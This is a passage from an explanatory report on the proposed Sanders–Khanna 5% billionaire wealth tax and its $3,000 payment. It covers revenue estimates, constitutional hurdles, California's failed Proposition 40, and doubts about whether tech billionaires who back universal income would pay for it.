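| Link to AI | None in the rules | Musk's answer to unemployment caused by AI |
| Source of money | Borrowing at first, then the billionaire tax | New money, as Musk has explained it |

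The two plans are most alike in who qualifies. If the sponsors' cost figure is right, the payment would reach almost everyone, with or without a job. A small payment to nearly everyone is arguably closer to Musk's idea than a large payment to laid-off workers would be.

Spread over a year, the $3,000 payment is $250 a month, a quarter of the $1,000 that many basic income plans propose and a twelfth of what Diamandis would pay. For a single worker who has lost a $60,000 salary, it would replace about 18 days' pay. Congress could raise the amount later.

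A more serious difference is that the payment comes only once. People with a regular income can retrain for a year or turn down a bad job because they know next month's check will come. A single payment may help them a great deal by letting them catch up on rent or pay off a credit card, but afterward they depend on wages as much as before. The bill contains no second payment and leaves almost no money for one. Khanna may not want one either, since he prefers creating jobs to paying people who have none.

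He called the check a start, but recent experience gives little reason to expect regular payments to follow. The government sent most Americans three checks within about a year, the last for $1,400, and Congress did not make them regular. A payment can still build support for the next one, especially if voters see billionaires paying for it.

The tax is a more convincing first step than the check. The IRS has already shown that it can pay nearly the whole country, so a fourth round of payments would add little. A yearly tax on billionaires would be new, and it would keep raising money long after people had spent their $3,000. A later Congress could use that money for regular checks, but would have to take it from health care, housing, child care or teachers' pay.

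## The 5% billionaire tax and how much it would raise

Saez and Zucman estimate that the billionaire tax would raise $4.4 trillion over ten years. The other two estimates are $3.3 trillion and $2.3 trillion. The estimates differ mostly because of different assumptions about how much wealth would escape the tax.

### How the tax would work

Each December 31, billionaires would total their worldwide assets and subtract their debts. According to CongressDocket, a married couple would count as one taxpayer, and parents would include assets owned by their children under 18. The $1 billion threshold would rise with inflation after 2026. If someone died partway through a year, the heirs would owe tax only for the days that person was alive. According to PRIA, nobody could deduct the wealth tax from taxable income.

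Counting a couple's wealth together stops a husband from avoiding the tax by giving half his shares to his wife. It also gives some couples a reason to divorce, because two spouses with $600 million each would owe the tax only while married.

The trust rules serve a similar purpose. In a grantor trust, the creator keeps enough control that tax law treats the assets as still theirs. The bill would count those assets as part of the creator's fortune, and gifts that can still be taken back as part of the giver's. It would also combine the holdings of related trusts of other kinds, so that a family could not avoid the tax by dividing $5 billion among ten trusts that each fall below the threshold.

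The IRS receives yearly reports of wages, dividends and sales, but it has no comparable record of what people own. The bill would create one, a federal "registry of ownership for assets". Watson and Durante of the Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of wealth taxes, explain in *How Much Revenue Would Senator Sanders’ Wealth Tax Proposal Really Raise?* that taxpayers would have to report yearly values for investment accounts, real estate and private businesses.

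The IRS would have to audit at least half of the people who owe the tax each year, and it would receive 1% of the revenue for enforcement. By the sponsors' figures, that is $3.7 billion a year, or nearly $4 million per billionaire. The National Taxpayers Union's *Analysis of 2026 Tax Proposals* (2026) points out that the IRS would have to build the enforcement system before receiving any of this money, because the funding comes from the tax itself.

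American citizens would owe the tax even if they moved abroad. Those who gave up their citizenship would pay a rate of 60% for that year instead of 5%. Foreigners who live abroad would pay only on what they own in the United States.

### All of the fortune, or only the part above $1 billion

Published accounts disagree about whether the 5% tax would apply to a billionaire's whole fortune or only to the part above $1 billion. Someone with $1.5 billion would owe $75 million under the first reading and $25 million under the second. InvestmentNews' *Bernie Sanders' latest billionaire tax proposal faces familiar questions* (2026) describes a tax on assets "above $1 billion", and PRIA and CongressDocket use similar words. Watson and Durante say the tax would apply to the whole fortune once it passed the threshold, as does the National Taxpayers Union.

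The second reading has better support. A phrase like "assets above $1 billion" can describe either design, but the two critical groups considered the question directly and gave the same answer. Both oppose the tax and may have been looking for flaws, but its supporters Saez and Zucman also apply the 5% to every dollar billionaires own. CongressDocket's digest defines the people who owe the tax as those who meet the threshold, and a tax on the excess alone would hardly need that definition. The bill that Senator Warren's office (2024) published for her own wealth tax taxes only the excess in the usual way, with a rate of 0% on the first slice of wealth and higher rates on the slices above it. The figures below assume that the whole fortune is taxable, though the exact wording of the bill's new section 2901 would be better evidence.

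If the tax applies to a billionaire's entire net worth, it has a cliff at $1 billion. The National Taxpayers Union compares a person worth $975 million, who owes nothing, with one worth $1 billion, who owes $50 million and ends up with $950 million. Anyone worth between $1 billion and about $1.05 billion would have less than $1 billion left after paying. Someone with $1.04 billion would owe $52 million, so she would keep more by giving $41 million to charity and owing nothing.

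Watson and Durante warn that the cliff could make the tax raise far less than advertised in the long run. But most of the wealth belongs to people far above the threshold. The average American billionaire has $8.7 billion, and even if 200 people just over the threshold fell below it, the government would lose only about $10 billion a year.

Congress could remove the cliff by taxing only the excess. That would exempt $1 billion for each of 938 billionaires:

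938 × $1 billion × 5% × 0.9 ≈ $42 billion a year

The 0.9 allows for the 10% avoidance and evasion that Saez and Zucman assume. First-year revenue would fall from $368.5 billion to about $326 billion, and the ten-year total from $4.4 trillion to roughly $3.9 trillion. The sponsors have already assigned nearly all of the $4.4 trillion, so this change would leave them about half a trillion dollars short.

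### The sponsors' estimate and Musk's bill

Saez and Zucman start from the Forbes list of billionaires. On January 1, 2026, it showed 938 Americans with a combined $8,189 billion. The first-year calculation has only three numbers:

$8,189 billion × 5% × 0.9 = $368.5 billion

They then assume that the taxed fortunes will grow at about the same pace as the economy. Ten yearly payments that start at $368.5 billion and grow by 4% a year, counting inflation, add up to $4.4 trillion. (Their letter labels the period "2026-2037", which is two years too long.)

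They chose this growth rate because, they say, top fortunes have grown about 5 points a year faster than the economy, and a 5% tax would cancel the difference. But the figures in their letter compare fortunes with family income. From 1982 to 2025, the average fortune at the very top grew by 6.5% a year after inflation, while average family income grew by 1.2% and the whole economy by a little under 3%. A fortune that grows by 6.5% and then loses 5% to the tax ends the year 1.2% larger, so it would keep up with family income but fall behind the economy. Using this lower growth rate changes the total very little. With 2% inflation, the ten payments would come to about $4.3 trillion.

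Musk would owe about $42 billion, which is 5% of his $833 billion fortune. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also listed Larry Page, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison, who would each owe between $9 billion and $13 billion. Together the five would owe about $86 billion, roughly a fifth of what the tax would raise if nobody avoided it. The revenue would therefore depend heavily on the share prices of a few technology companies.

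Those prices move quickly. Musk first became a trillionaire in June and dropped below the mark less than two weeks later (Compton, 2026, *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune*). He was above it again in early October (Burleigh, 2026, *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*), and a tax based on that day would have cost him more than $50 billion. On December 3, the Russian state outlet RT (2026) reported that his wealth had grown by $452 billion, or 100.7%, in a year, which implies a fortune of about $900 billion and a tax of $45 billion. If Musk's shares lost half their value between December 31 and the day he paid in the spring, the tax would take 10% of what he had left.

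Musk would also owe income tax on any shares he sold to pay the wealth tax. If nearly the whole sale price were profit, taxed at the top federal rate of 23.8%, he would have to sell about $55 billion of shares to have $42 billion left for the wealth tax. The other $13 billion would also go to the Treasury. Saez and Zucman leave out this income tax, so their estimate is too low in that respect.

### The two lower estimates

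Watson and Durante get from $4.4 trillion to $3.3 trillion by changing the avoidance rate. They use a semi-elasticity of –8, which means each percentage point of wealth tax reduces reported wealth by about 8%. This figure is meant to cover people hiding assets, undervaluing them, giving them away, spending more or saving less.

Five points of tax do not reduce reported wealth by 40%, because each reduction applies to what is left after the earlier ones. The usual formula treats the reductions as continuous:

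share of wealth still taxed = e^(–8 × 0.05) = e^(–0.4) ≈ 0.67

So about 33% of the wealth would escape the tax. The tax would raise about $274 billion in the first year ($8,189 billion × 5% × 0.67) and about $3.3 trillion over ten years ($4.4 trillion × 0.67 ÷ 0.90).

Saez and Zucman's estimate is optimistic. Under the same formula, their assumption that only 10% of the wealth would escape a 5% tax implies a semi-elasticity of about –2, a quarter of the response that Watson and Durante expect. Warren's presidential campaign also used –8, even though it supported a wealth tax. In 2019 Saez and Zucman assumed that 15% of the wealth would escape her first plan, which had rates of only 2% and 3%. A higher rate gives people more reason to avoid a tax, so the new figure should probably be above 15%. Their best defense is that Warren's tax would have covered some 75,000 households, while this one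 would cover fewer than a thousand people, half of whom the IRS would audit every year.

Kyle Pomerleau of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, estimates that the tax would raise about $2.3 trillion. He called the sponsors' estimate "too high by nearly a factor of two", The Center Square reported. He thinks Saez and Zucman ignore existing tax avoidance, and argues that a person who has hidden an asset from the income tax will not report it for a wealth tax. He also expects people to respond more strongly to the new tax and fortunes to grow more slowly under it.

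| Estimate | Wealth that escapes the tax | Revenue over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Saez and Zucman | 10% | $4.4 trillion |
| Watson and Durante | 33% | $3.3 trillion |
| Pomerleau | about 53%, if all of the difference came from avoidance | $2.3 trillion |

Pomerleau's argument about hidden assets is weaker for assets that Forbes has never found. Forbes builds its list largely from public information, such as who owns how many shares of a listed company. Assets it has missed are not part of the $8,189 billion, so failing to tax them does not reduce the estimate. His argument is stronger for assets that Forbes credits to a billionaire but that legally belong to a trust or a foundation. The bill's trust rules would make some of these taxable. The National Taxpayers Union says the bill leaves the treatment of private charities to the Treasury, although Saez and Zucman have argued in the past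 that a wealth tax must count them.

Even the lowest estimate averages $230 billion a year, but that would leave the sponsors about $2 trillion short of what they want to spend.

### Audits, private companies and departures

The tax would apply to so few people that the IRS could examine each one closely. If it audited half of them, its 1% share of the revenue would be almost $8 million per audit. The average billionaire would owe more than $400 million before any avoidance, so an audit that found even a small part of a fortune missing would probably pay for itself.

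Audits work best for assets with a market price. Anyone can look up the value of a million Amazon shares on December 31. A private company has no such price, and its owner may honestly value it at $2 billion while an IRS appraiser values it at $3 billion. That difference would change the tax by $50 million a year. Disagreements matter even more near the threshold, where valuing a company at $1.05 billion instead of $950 million would raise the tax from nothing to $52.5 million.

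The bill requires the Treasury to write valuation rules similar to those of the estate tax. The National Taxpayers Union cites Michael Jackson's estate as an example of how badly such rules can work. When Jackson died in 2009, his heirs valued the rights to his name and likeness at $2,105, and the IRS valued them at $434 million. After a 12-year legal fight, a judge set the value at $4 million. The estate tax can cause such a dispute only once per person, but a wealth tax could cause one every year. The bill would let owners of hard-to-value assets use a special valuation option at most every other year. Jackson's likeness is an extreme case, though, and companies with sales and profits are easier to appraise.

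Leaving the country is probably a smaller threat to the revenue. Saez and Zucman expect few billionaires to leave, and the 60% tax on renouncing citizenship supports that expectation. With a fortune of $833 billion, Musk would owe about $500 billion. The annual 5% tax would take about 18 years to remove the same share of a fortune, since 0.95^18 ≈ 0.40, so a 75-year-old billionaire would have little reason to leave. A 40-year-old who expects the tax to last for the rest of her life might still prefer to leave, because after 30 years of paying it she would have only 21% of what she would otherwise have.

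But a person who renounced before the law took effect would presumably owe only the existing exit tax, which treats a departing citizen's assets as if she had sold them and taxes the gain at less than half the 60% rate. A bill that looked likely to pass could therefore lead some people to renounce while Congress was still debating it.

### How much of a billionaire's return the tax would take

The top income tax rate is 37%, but a 5% wealth tax on assets earning 5% amounts to a 100% tax on the return, according to Watson and Durante. The exact figure is slightly higher. A $1 billion fortune that earns 5% grows to $1.05 billion by December 31, so the tax is $52.5 million on a gain of $50 million, or 105%.

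The share depends on how much the assets earn:

| Return before the wealth tax | Share of the return the tax takes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 105% |
| 6.5% | 82% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 20% | 30% |

Judging by Saez and Zucman's figure of 6.5%, most top fortunes seem to do better than the critics' example. At that rate, the tax would take about four-fifths of the growth after inflation. The figure is an imperfect measure of what one billionaire can expect. Forbes drops people whose fortunes shrink and adds people whose fortunes grow quickly, which raises the average. On the other hand, the figure is what remains after billionaires have paid their current taxes, spent money and given some away, so their investments must have earned more.

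On this evidence, the tax would usually take less than a top fortune earns, but far more than Khanna's word "modest" implies. Saez and Zucman openly describe this effect and consider it one of the tax's purposes. They calculate that 15 years of the tax would cut a typical billionaire's wealth to about half of what it would have been. They also calculate that if the tax had existed since 1980, the ten richest Americans would have had $888 billion at the end of 2025 instead of $2,562 billion.

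Benjamin Jaros of the Hoover Institution and William Dougan of Clemson University equate the tax to an income tax of 52.5%. Their figure is much lower than 100% apparently because it measures how much the tax reduces an asset's value to an investor who must pay it forever. Suppose an asset pays $5 a year and safe investments return 5%. Without either tax, the asset is worth $100. An investor who owed 5% of its value every year would pay only $47.50 for it, and an income tax of 52.5% would lower the price by the same amount. Adding the current tax on capital gains, Jaros and Dougan put the total burden at more than 76% and say that an investment would have to earn 21.1% to break even.

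That would probably do limited harm to American business, because billionaires own only around a twentieth of household wealth, and the pension funds, foreigners and millionaires who could buy their shares would not owe the tax. A project that earns 10% would still attract those buyers. Private start-ups could have more trouble, because a founder who needs cash for the tax may find few people willing to buy a small stake. The National Taxpayers Union fears that such founders would end up selling to larger competitors.

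Watson and Durante warn that if billionaires save less and foreigners buy the shares instead, American companies will still get their capital, but more of the profits will leave the country. Billionaires could also spend more of their money, since whatever they spend can't be taxed the next year. That would shrink the tax base, but few people could spend even a small part of a fortune like Musk's on themselves.

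### What slower or faster growth would do to the revenue

Saez and Zucman's total depends on billionaires' fortunes continuing to grow. If those fortunes grew by only 4% a year after inflation, the 5% tax would shrink them slightly in real terms. At that growth rate, with 2% inflation and 10% avoidance, the government would collect about $3.8 trillion over the decade, roughly $600 billion less than their total. That reduction is a little more than half of what Watson and Durante's higher avoidance rate would cause.

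Billionaire wealth could also grow much faster. It rose by 20% in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 22% in 2025, partly because new people joined the list. If it kept rising by 20% a year before each year's tax was taken out, the tax would raise about $7.1 trillion over ten years. So the tax would raise the most in the future that Musk predicts, provided that the owners of AI and robots capture much of the new wealth. If AI stocks crashed, the tax would raise less, and the government would lose income tax revenue at the same time.

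### Europe's wealth taxes

Twelve OECD countries had wealth taxes in 1990, according to the Hoover Institution, and by 2025 only Colombia, Norway, Spain and Switzerland did. Kent Smetters, who runs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, told Fortune (2026) that almost all the repealed taxes had raised 0.3% of GDP or less, and that they were expensive to administer. Saez and Zucman expect the American tax to raise 1.2% of GDP. Switzerland's tax raises that much, but it reaches far into the middle class.

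The comparison is less damaging than it seems, because the American tax base is unusually large. The fortunes on the Forbes list equal more than a quarter of annual US output. Sanders and Khanna would tax them at 5%, a higher rate than any OECD country's wealth tax. Spain comes closest, with a top rate of 3.5%.

The Cato Institute's *Failures of Wealth Taxation* notes that France abolished its broad wealth tax in 2018 but is now debating whether to bring it back, and that a number of Norway's richest taxpayers left for Switzerland after Norway raised its rate in 2022. Switzerland also taxes wealth, but more lightly. European wealth taxes generally depend on where a person lives, so moving can end the obligation. An American billionaire who moved to Zurich would still owe the 5% unless she gave up her citizenship and paid the 60%. Europe's difficulties with valuation are more relevant, because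 taxing by citizenship doesn't make a private company any easier to value.

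## Whether a billionaire tax is lawful and could pass

The US Constitution poses an obstacle to a federal wealth tax that European wealth taxes did not face. It requires Congress to apportion any "direct" tax, which means dividing the total among the states by population. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, lifted this requirement for "taxes on incomes" but does not mention wealth. The billionaire tax would charge 5% in every state, so it would not be apportioned, and it would be unconstitutional if it is a direct tax and not a tax on income.

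### What apportionment would do to the tax

Suppose the country has two states with 10 million people each, and Congress wants to raise $10 billion from their billionaires. Because the populations are equal, apportionment requires each state's billionaires to pay $5 billion in total.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 10 million |
| Wealth of its billionaires | $190 billion | $10 billion |
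| Tax at a uniform 5% | $9.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Tax under apportionment | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Rate needed to raise it | 2.6% | 50% |

A billionaire in State B would pay 19 times the rate of one in State A. If all of State B's billionaires moved away to escape the higher rate, Congress would still have to raise $5 billion from State B but would have no billionaires there to tax.

Billionaires are spread just as unevenly across the real states. California has roughly one in nine Americans, but Khanna counted 250 billionaires there in October 2026, worth $2.2 trillion. Apportionment would cut the tax rate for California's billionaires to about 2%, and billionaires in states with few of them would have to make up the difference. No Congress would pass such a tax, so the dispute is about whether the apportionment rule applies.

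### Whether a wealth tax is "direct"

The Constitution gives only one example of a direct tax, a "capitation", which charges each person the same amount. In *Hylton v. United States* (1796), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on carriages that Congress had not apportioned. Justice Samuel Chase used an example much like the one above, with two states that had equal populations but different numbers of carriages. He concluded that by "direct taxes" the framers could have meant only taxes that Congress can sensibly apportion, and thought these might be only head taxes and taxes on land.

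Dawn Johnsen and Walter Dellinger (2018), in *The Constitutionality of a National Wealth Tax*, defend a similarly narrow reading. They see apportionment as part of the founders' compromise over slavery and think courts should not extend it to a modern wealth tax. Even under their reading, taxing the land in a billionaire's fortune could raise an apportionment problem. Congress could exempt land, but that would encourage billionaires to buy more of it.

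The legal argument against the tax rests mainly on *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Company* (1895). The Court voted five to four to strike down an income tax because it covered rent and dividends. It reasoned that a tax on the income from property is in effect a tax on the property, and therefore a direct tax. The Sixteenth Amendment reversed that result for income but did not change the Court's view of property taxes. In the 2012 case on President Obama's health care law, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court had continued to regard taxes on personal property as direct. The billionaire tax would tax people for owning shares, which are personal property.

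Opponents also have an answer to Chase. The law professor Erik Jensen has argued that the framers wanted direct taxes to be hard to use. If so, the absurd rates in State B are no reason to ignore the rule.

The sponsors would have a hard time describing the billionaire tax as an income tax, because someone whose fortune fell from $3 billion to $2 billion during the year would still owe $100 million.

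### What the Supreme Court decided in *Moore*

The Court came close to addressing these questions in *Moore v. United States* (2024). Charles and Kathleen Moore had invested $40,000 in an Indian company that sells tools to farmers. The company reinvested its profits and never paid them a dividend. In 2017 Congress imposed a one-time tax on American shareholders for profits that certain foreign companies had kept abroad, and the Moores owed nearly $15,000. They argued that they had received no income, so the tax was a direct tax that Congress had failed to apportion.

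The Court ruled against them by seven votes to two. Five justices reasoned that the company had earned income and that Congress could tax the shareholders on their share of it, as it has long taxed partners on a partnership's income. They said they were not deciding whether Congress may tax wealth, net worth, or gains on unsold assets.

Four of the nine justices went further and said that a gain must be "realized" before Congress can tax it as income without apportionment. They were Amy Coney Barrett and Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, and the two dissenters, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch. Shareholders usually realize a gain when they sell. Their view was a bad sign for the 2021 plan to tax billionaires' yearly gains, because that plan would need to count as an income tax.

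The Sanders–Khanna bill is legally weaker than the 2021 plan because it taxes the assets themselves. The majority in *Moore* also described direct taxes as taxes on persons or property. The Court would therefore probably strike down the billionaire tax unless it narrowed or abandoned what it said about property in *Pollock*. A constitutional amendment would settle the matter, but it would need approval from two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and 38 of the 50 states.

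The government would borrow to send out the $3,000 payments before it collected any tax, so if the courts struck down the tax, it would lose the revenue meant to cover that borrowing.

### The bill in Congress

Sanders introduced S. 3956 on March 2, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee. Khanna introduced H.R. 7767 the next day. The House sent it to Ways and Means, which writes tax law, and to three other committees that handle the bill's spending programs. The House had taken no further action on it by mid-June, according to Quiver Quantitative, a website that tracks legislation.

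At that point it had six cosponsors: Yassamin Ansari, Al Green, Adelita Grijalva, Robin Kelly, Eleanor Holmes Norton and Melanie Stansbury. Norton represents Washington, D.C., and cannot vote on the House floor, so the bill had six certain votes out of 435, counting Khanna's own.

Khanna's bill had six cosponsors, while more than 30 House Democrats cosponsored a rival wealth tax bill by Pramila Jayapal of Washington State, U.S. Congress' *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026* (2026). It shares its name with Warren's earlier bills, which taxed wealth above $50 million at lower rates. Five of Khanna's cosponsors also cosponsored Jayapal's bill, although Khanna did not. Khanna's 5% rate or the long spending list that came with it may have put some of the others off.

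Republicans hold majorities in both chambers until the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so a billionaire tax is practically impossible to pass before then. Bills that have not become law expire when the Congress ends. Sanders, whose term runs until 2031, could reintroduce his bill, but it would get a new number and start over in committee.

The next Congress will be friendlier to a billionaire tax. Democrats won both chambers on November 3, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). President Trump's veto, the Senate filibuster and moderate Democrats who dislike raising taxes remain obstacles (Rainey, 2026, *Democrats Eye New Wealth Taxes, Even as California Ballot Initiative Falters*).

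The filibuster is the easiest of these to get around. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, but a procedure called budget reconciliation lets a simple majority pass tax and spending measures. Republicans used it for their 2025 budget law. The veto is much harder to get around, because overriding it takes two-thirds of both chambers. Even if every Democrat voted for the billionaire tax, it would fall about 35 votes short of that in the House and up to 13 short in the Senate. Unless Trump changes his mind, the tax cannot become law before 2029.

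The moderates will matter most if Democrats also win the presidency. In 2021 the party held the White House and both chambers of Congress, but President Biden's Build Back Better plan collapsed because Democrats could not agree on it. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wrote a plan that year to tax billionaires' yearly gains. If he becomes the committee's chairman, he may prefer his own plan to Sanders's.

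Other Democrats want to tax income more heavily. Rainey describes a plan from Sen. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland for a surtax that starts at 5% on income above $1 million and reaches 12% for people who earn more than $5 million. The top rate on capital gains would rise from 23.8% to 35.8%. The Sixteenth Amendment plainly allows a tax on income, but a founder who draws no salary and sells no shares would still owe nothing.

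### Proposition 40

While the federal bill was in committee, California voters rejected a similar tax. The apportionment rule binds only Congress, so a state can tax wealth if its constitution permits it. Proposition 40 would have amended California's constitution to impose a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of resident billionaires. Its sponsor, the health care union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, wanted to replace federal health funding that Trump's budget law had cut. According to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026), 90% of the revenue would have gone to health care and the rest to schools, food aid and administering the tax.

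Like the federal bill, California's tax would have applied to the whole fortune, but it had no cliff at the threshold. According to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*, the rate would have climbed from 0% at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion. If it climbed evenly, someone worth $1.05 billion would have owed 2.5%, or about $26 million, and kept almost $1.024 billion. Under the federal bill, the same person would owe $52.5 million and drop below $1 billion. Congress could fix the cliff by copying California's phase-in, which would lose much less revenue than exempting everyone's first $1 billion.

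The measure applied to anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote. The early cutoff was meant to stop billionaires from leaving once they saw the tax coming, but Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, anticipated it and began moving away before that date. Mark Zuckerberg planned to stay. Under a deal with his company, Meta, he would receive non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company, and in return he promised to remain in California for eight years.

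The California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* predicted a court challenge to the backdated residence rule. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court let Congress apply a tax change to the previous year. But that change corrected a mistake in an existing tax, whereas Proposition 40 would have created a new tax. Because the measure failed, courts no longer need to decide whether the rule was lawful.

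### Newsom's objection and his alternative

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat who may run for president in 2028, became the measure's most prominent opponent. He argued that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their future income tax payments. In June the union offered to cut the rate to 2%, but Newsom's office said the tax was still fundamentally flawed, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins* (2026).

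Economists disagreed about whether the state would gain. A paper co-written by one of the measure's drafters estimated that the tax would raise about $100 billion, while a Hoover Institution paper estimated about $30 billion. The Hoover paper also calculated that the state would end up $38.9 billion worse off after losing income tax from billionaires who left, which implies about $69 billion in lost income tax. The drafters' side put the billionaires' total state income tax at $3.2 billion a year, so California would have to lose all of it for more than 21 years to reach $69 billion. For Hoover's estimate to be right, either most of the billionaires would have to leave for good, or they must pay much more than the drafters think. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office expected a smaller loss, of less than $1 billion a year.

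Newsom's objection is much weaker against a federal tax. Brin can avoid California's taxes by living in Nevada, but he would owe the federal billionaire tax in either state. Newsom favors a national tax. Newsweek describes his proposal as a minimum tax on people worth at least $100 million, and ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026) describes it as a tax focused on loans taken against assets. Wealthy owners can live on such loans for years without selling shares, and they owe no income tax on borrowed money.

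A tax on taking out a loan would be easier to defend in court than Khanna's tax, because courts have long treated taxes on transactions as indirect. But only borrowers would pay it. A founder could avoid it by living on dividends or selling a few shares, though she would then owe income tax on the dividends or gains.

Khanna saw the state measure as part of a national fight. On October 15 he called it the most important ballot initiative in America and asked whether his party would be "New Deal Democrats or donor class Democrats". Ten days earlier he had written that California's billionaires would be "just as rich" after paying. That is fair for a one-time 5% tax, since top fortunes have grown by more than 5% a year on average, but not for the annual federal tax. Saez and Zucman expect that after 15 years of the federal tax, a typical billionaire would have half the wealth they would have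 had without it.

### Why it lost

About 52% of voters rejected Proposition 40. The Associated Press called the result on November 9, six days after the election. Opponents outspent supporters ten to one. Their main committee raised $333 million, including $102 million from Brin, who listed his address as Reno, Nevada.

The same committee backed Proposition 42, which voters narrowly approved. The measure bans new state taxes on financial assets, and only another statewide vote can undo it. It might have blocked the billionaire tax even if Proposition 40 had won a majority, because the two measures conflicted and Proposition 42 had received about 450,000 more "yes" votes as of the November 9 count.

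The ban is a greater obstacle for California's legislature than for the union, whose measure already had to amend the state constitution. The union plans to try again in 2028 (LAist, *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax*, 2026), and Khanna has promised to fight for another wealth tax that year (Bramwell, *Ro Khanna Vows to Try Again if California Billionaire Tax Fails*, 2026). Proposition 42 has no effect on Congress.

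The defeat is still bad news for the federal bill. California is heavily Democratic, and Democrats did very well across the country that day. Wesley Hussey, a political scientist at California State University, Sacramento, told the Associated Press he did not expect such a favorable electorate again soon. But the vote was close despite the spending and the governor's opposition. Some people who voted no may have feared only that billionaires would move to another state.

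Voters were more supportive of taxes on high incomes. Washington State voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted higher rates for people with higher incomes. Californians extended an existing tax increase on individual incomes above $371,000. These results suggest many voters are willing to tax the income of the rich but are less sure about taxing their wealth.

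Polls can overstate a wealth tax's chance of passing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in January 2020, 64% of Americans agreed that the very rich should contribute "an extra share of their total wealth each year" to public programs. The question didn't include a tax rate or any drawbacks. In October 2026, a University of California, Berkeley, poll found that 45% of the state's registered voters supported Proposition 40, 43% opposed it and 12% were undecided. If the people who voted resembled those in the poll, the undecided voted against the tax by about three to one. National support for a 5% annual tax could shrink in the same way once opponents began advertising.

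### Whether the tax would stop at billionaires

A common objection to taxing a few very rich people is that Congress will later lower the threshold. Khanna gave this objection some support in July, when he said that a wealth tax should start at $50 million. The threshold in his own bill is $1 billion. Lowering it to $50 million would extend the tax from fewer than a thousand people to tens of thousands of households.

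People who warn that a narrow tax can spread usually cite the federal income tax. It reached only a small minority of Americans in 1913, but Congress extended it to most workers during the Second World War. In another case, Congress created the forerunner of the alternative minimum tax in 1969, after learning that 155 high-income households had paid no income tax. Because lawmakers did not tie the exemption to inflation, millions of households eventually owed the alternative minimum tax.

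The Sanders–Khanna bill would raise its threshold with inflation, so inflation alone would not bring more people under the tax. Congress would have to vote to lower the threshold, and tens of thousands of wealthy people would have good reason to object. Congress can also raise thresholds, as it did with the estate tax, whose exemption rose from $675,000 in 2001 to $15 million in 2026.

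## Whether the rich supporters of universal income would pay for it

Musk is the best-known supporter of universal high income, and he would also owe more under the billionaire tax than anyone else. Khanna drew attention to that overlap with his question in April. He asked it politely, but some of his colleagues in Congress openly stated the suspicion behind it, that technology billionaires like government checks only if somebody else pays for them.

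Set out in steps, the suspicion looks like this:

1. Checks big enough to live on require new taxes.
2. Those taxes must fall mainly on the people who gain most from AI.
3. The people who gain most from AI resist such taxes.
4. Their support for the checks is therefore empty.

Calling a billionaire's support for universal income "empty" could mean two things. He might not want the checks and praise them only to make AI less frightening, or he might sincerely want them but oppose every realistic way of paying for them. The second charge is easier to support, because critics can look up which taxes he has opposed but can seldom prove what he secretly wants.

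### Four Democrats, Sanders and a welcome

Sanders challenged Musk about universal high income four months before Khanna did. In a December 2025 video, which Common Dreams reported on, he told Musk he couldn't wait to hear how the plan would work. He had little faith in it because Donald Trump, "the guy you got elected", was taking health coverage away from 15 million people and cutting food aid.

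After Musk's April post, Sanders asked him on X where the money would come from if Musk, then worth $817 billion, would not back the billionaire tax, according to BeInCrypto's *Bernie Sanders Questions Elon Musk on Universal High Income* (2026). The tax would have cost Musk about $41 billion in the first year. Musk had apparently not answered Khanna's question, so it would be an overstatement to say that he had refused, but he had spoken against taxes on billionaires for years.

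Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York told Semafor a week after the exchange that she was "skeptical about their willingness to pay or incur the taxes necessary", and added that the taxes "would have to target AI". She is predicting what the billionaires will do when they face the taxes, so she could be right even if they all mean well today.

Rep. Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey, who has introduced a bill for a basic income pilot program, allowed that "some love must exist" deep in the billionaires' hearts, but she didn't think they were acting out of charity. "It's out of business," she said. One possible business reason is that people without wages cannot buy cars or pay for AI subscriptions. An owner who worried about this would sincerely want the checks, but he would want others to fund them, because a company that pays $100 in tax gets back only the small part that recipients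 spend on its products. Self-interest would therefore lead him to favor the checks and oppose the tax, but so would an honest belief that the checks need no tax.

Rep. Ilhan Omar of Minnesota, who has sponsored a similar pilot bill, said "Welcome on board" and called it important for "people like them" to join the effort. There is a good practical case for her view, since Congress would decide who pays, whatever Musk prefers, and his endorsement could reach people who would never listen to Omar. Khanna has put Musk's following on X at 240 million. The risk is that Musk also tells those followers that the checks need no tax, which would make it harder to pass a tax.

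The harshest criticism came from Khanna, who told Krugman in June that technology leaders who say "Just tax me so we can have universal income" are "not willing to pay the tax". He called their offers "empty rhetoric". His example was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who he said had proposed a tax of 2% a year on his company, payable in shares. Khanna estimated that after five years the tax might give each American about $1,000 a year. Paying everyone that much would cost about $340 billion a year. A 2% tax would raise that sum only if the companies taxed were worth about $17 trillion in total, so Khanna must have been thinking of a tax on many large companies, not just OpenAI.

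Altman is an odd example of unwillingness to pay, because he has proposed a tax on his own company, which at least goes further than Musk has. Khanna's arithmetic shows that the tax would raise too little for a real universal income. Altman also backed a study, published in 2024, that gave low-income Americans $1,000 payments. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Despite his new trillionaire status* that Altman has since turned away from basic income and now argues for "collective ownership".

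### How much the rich resist

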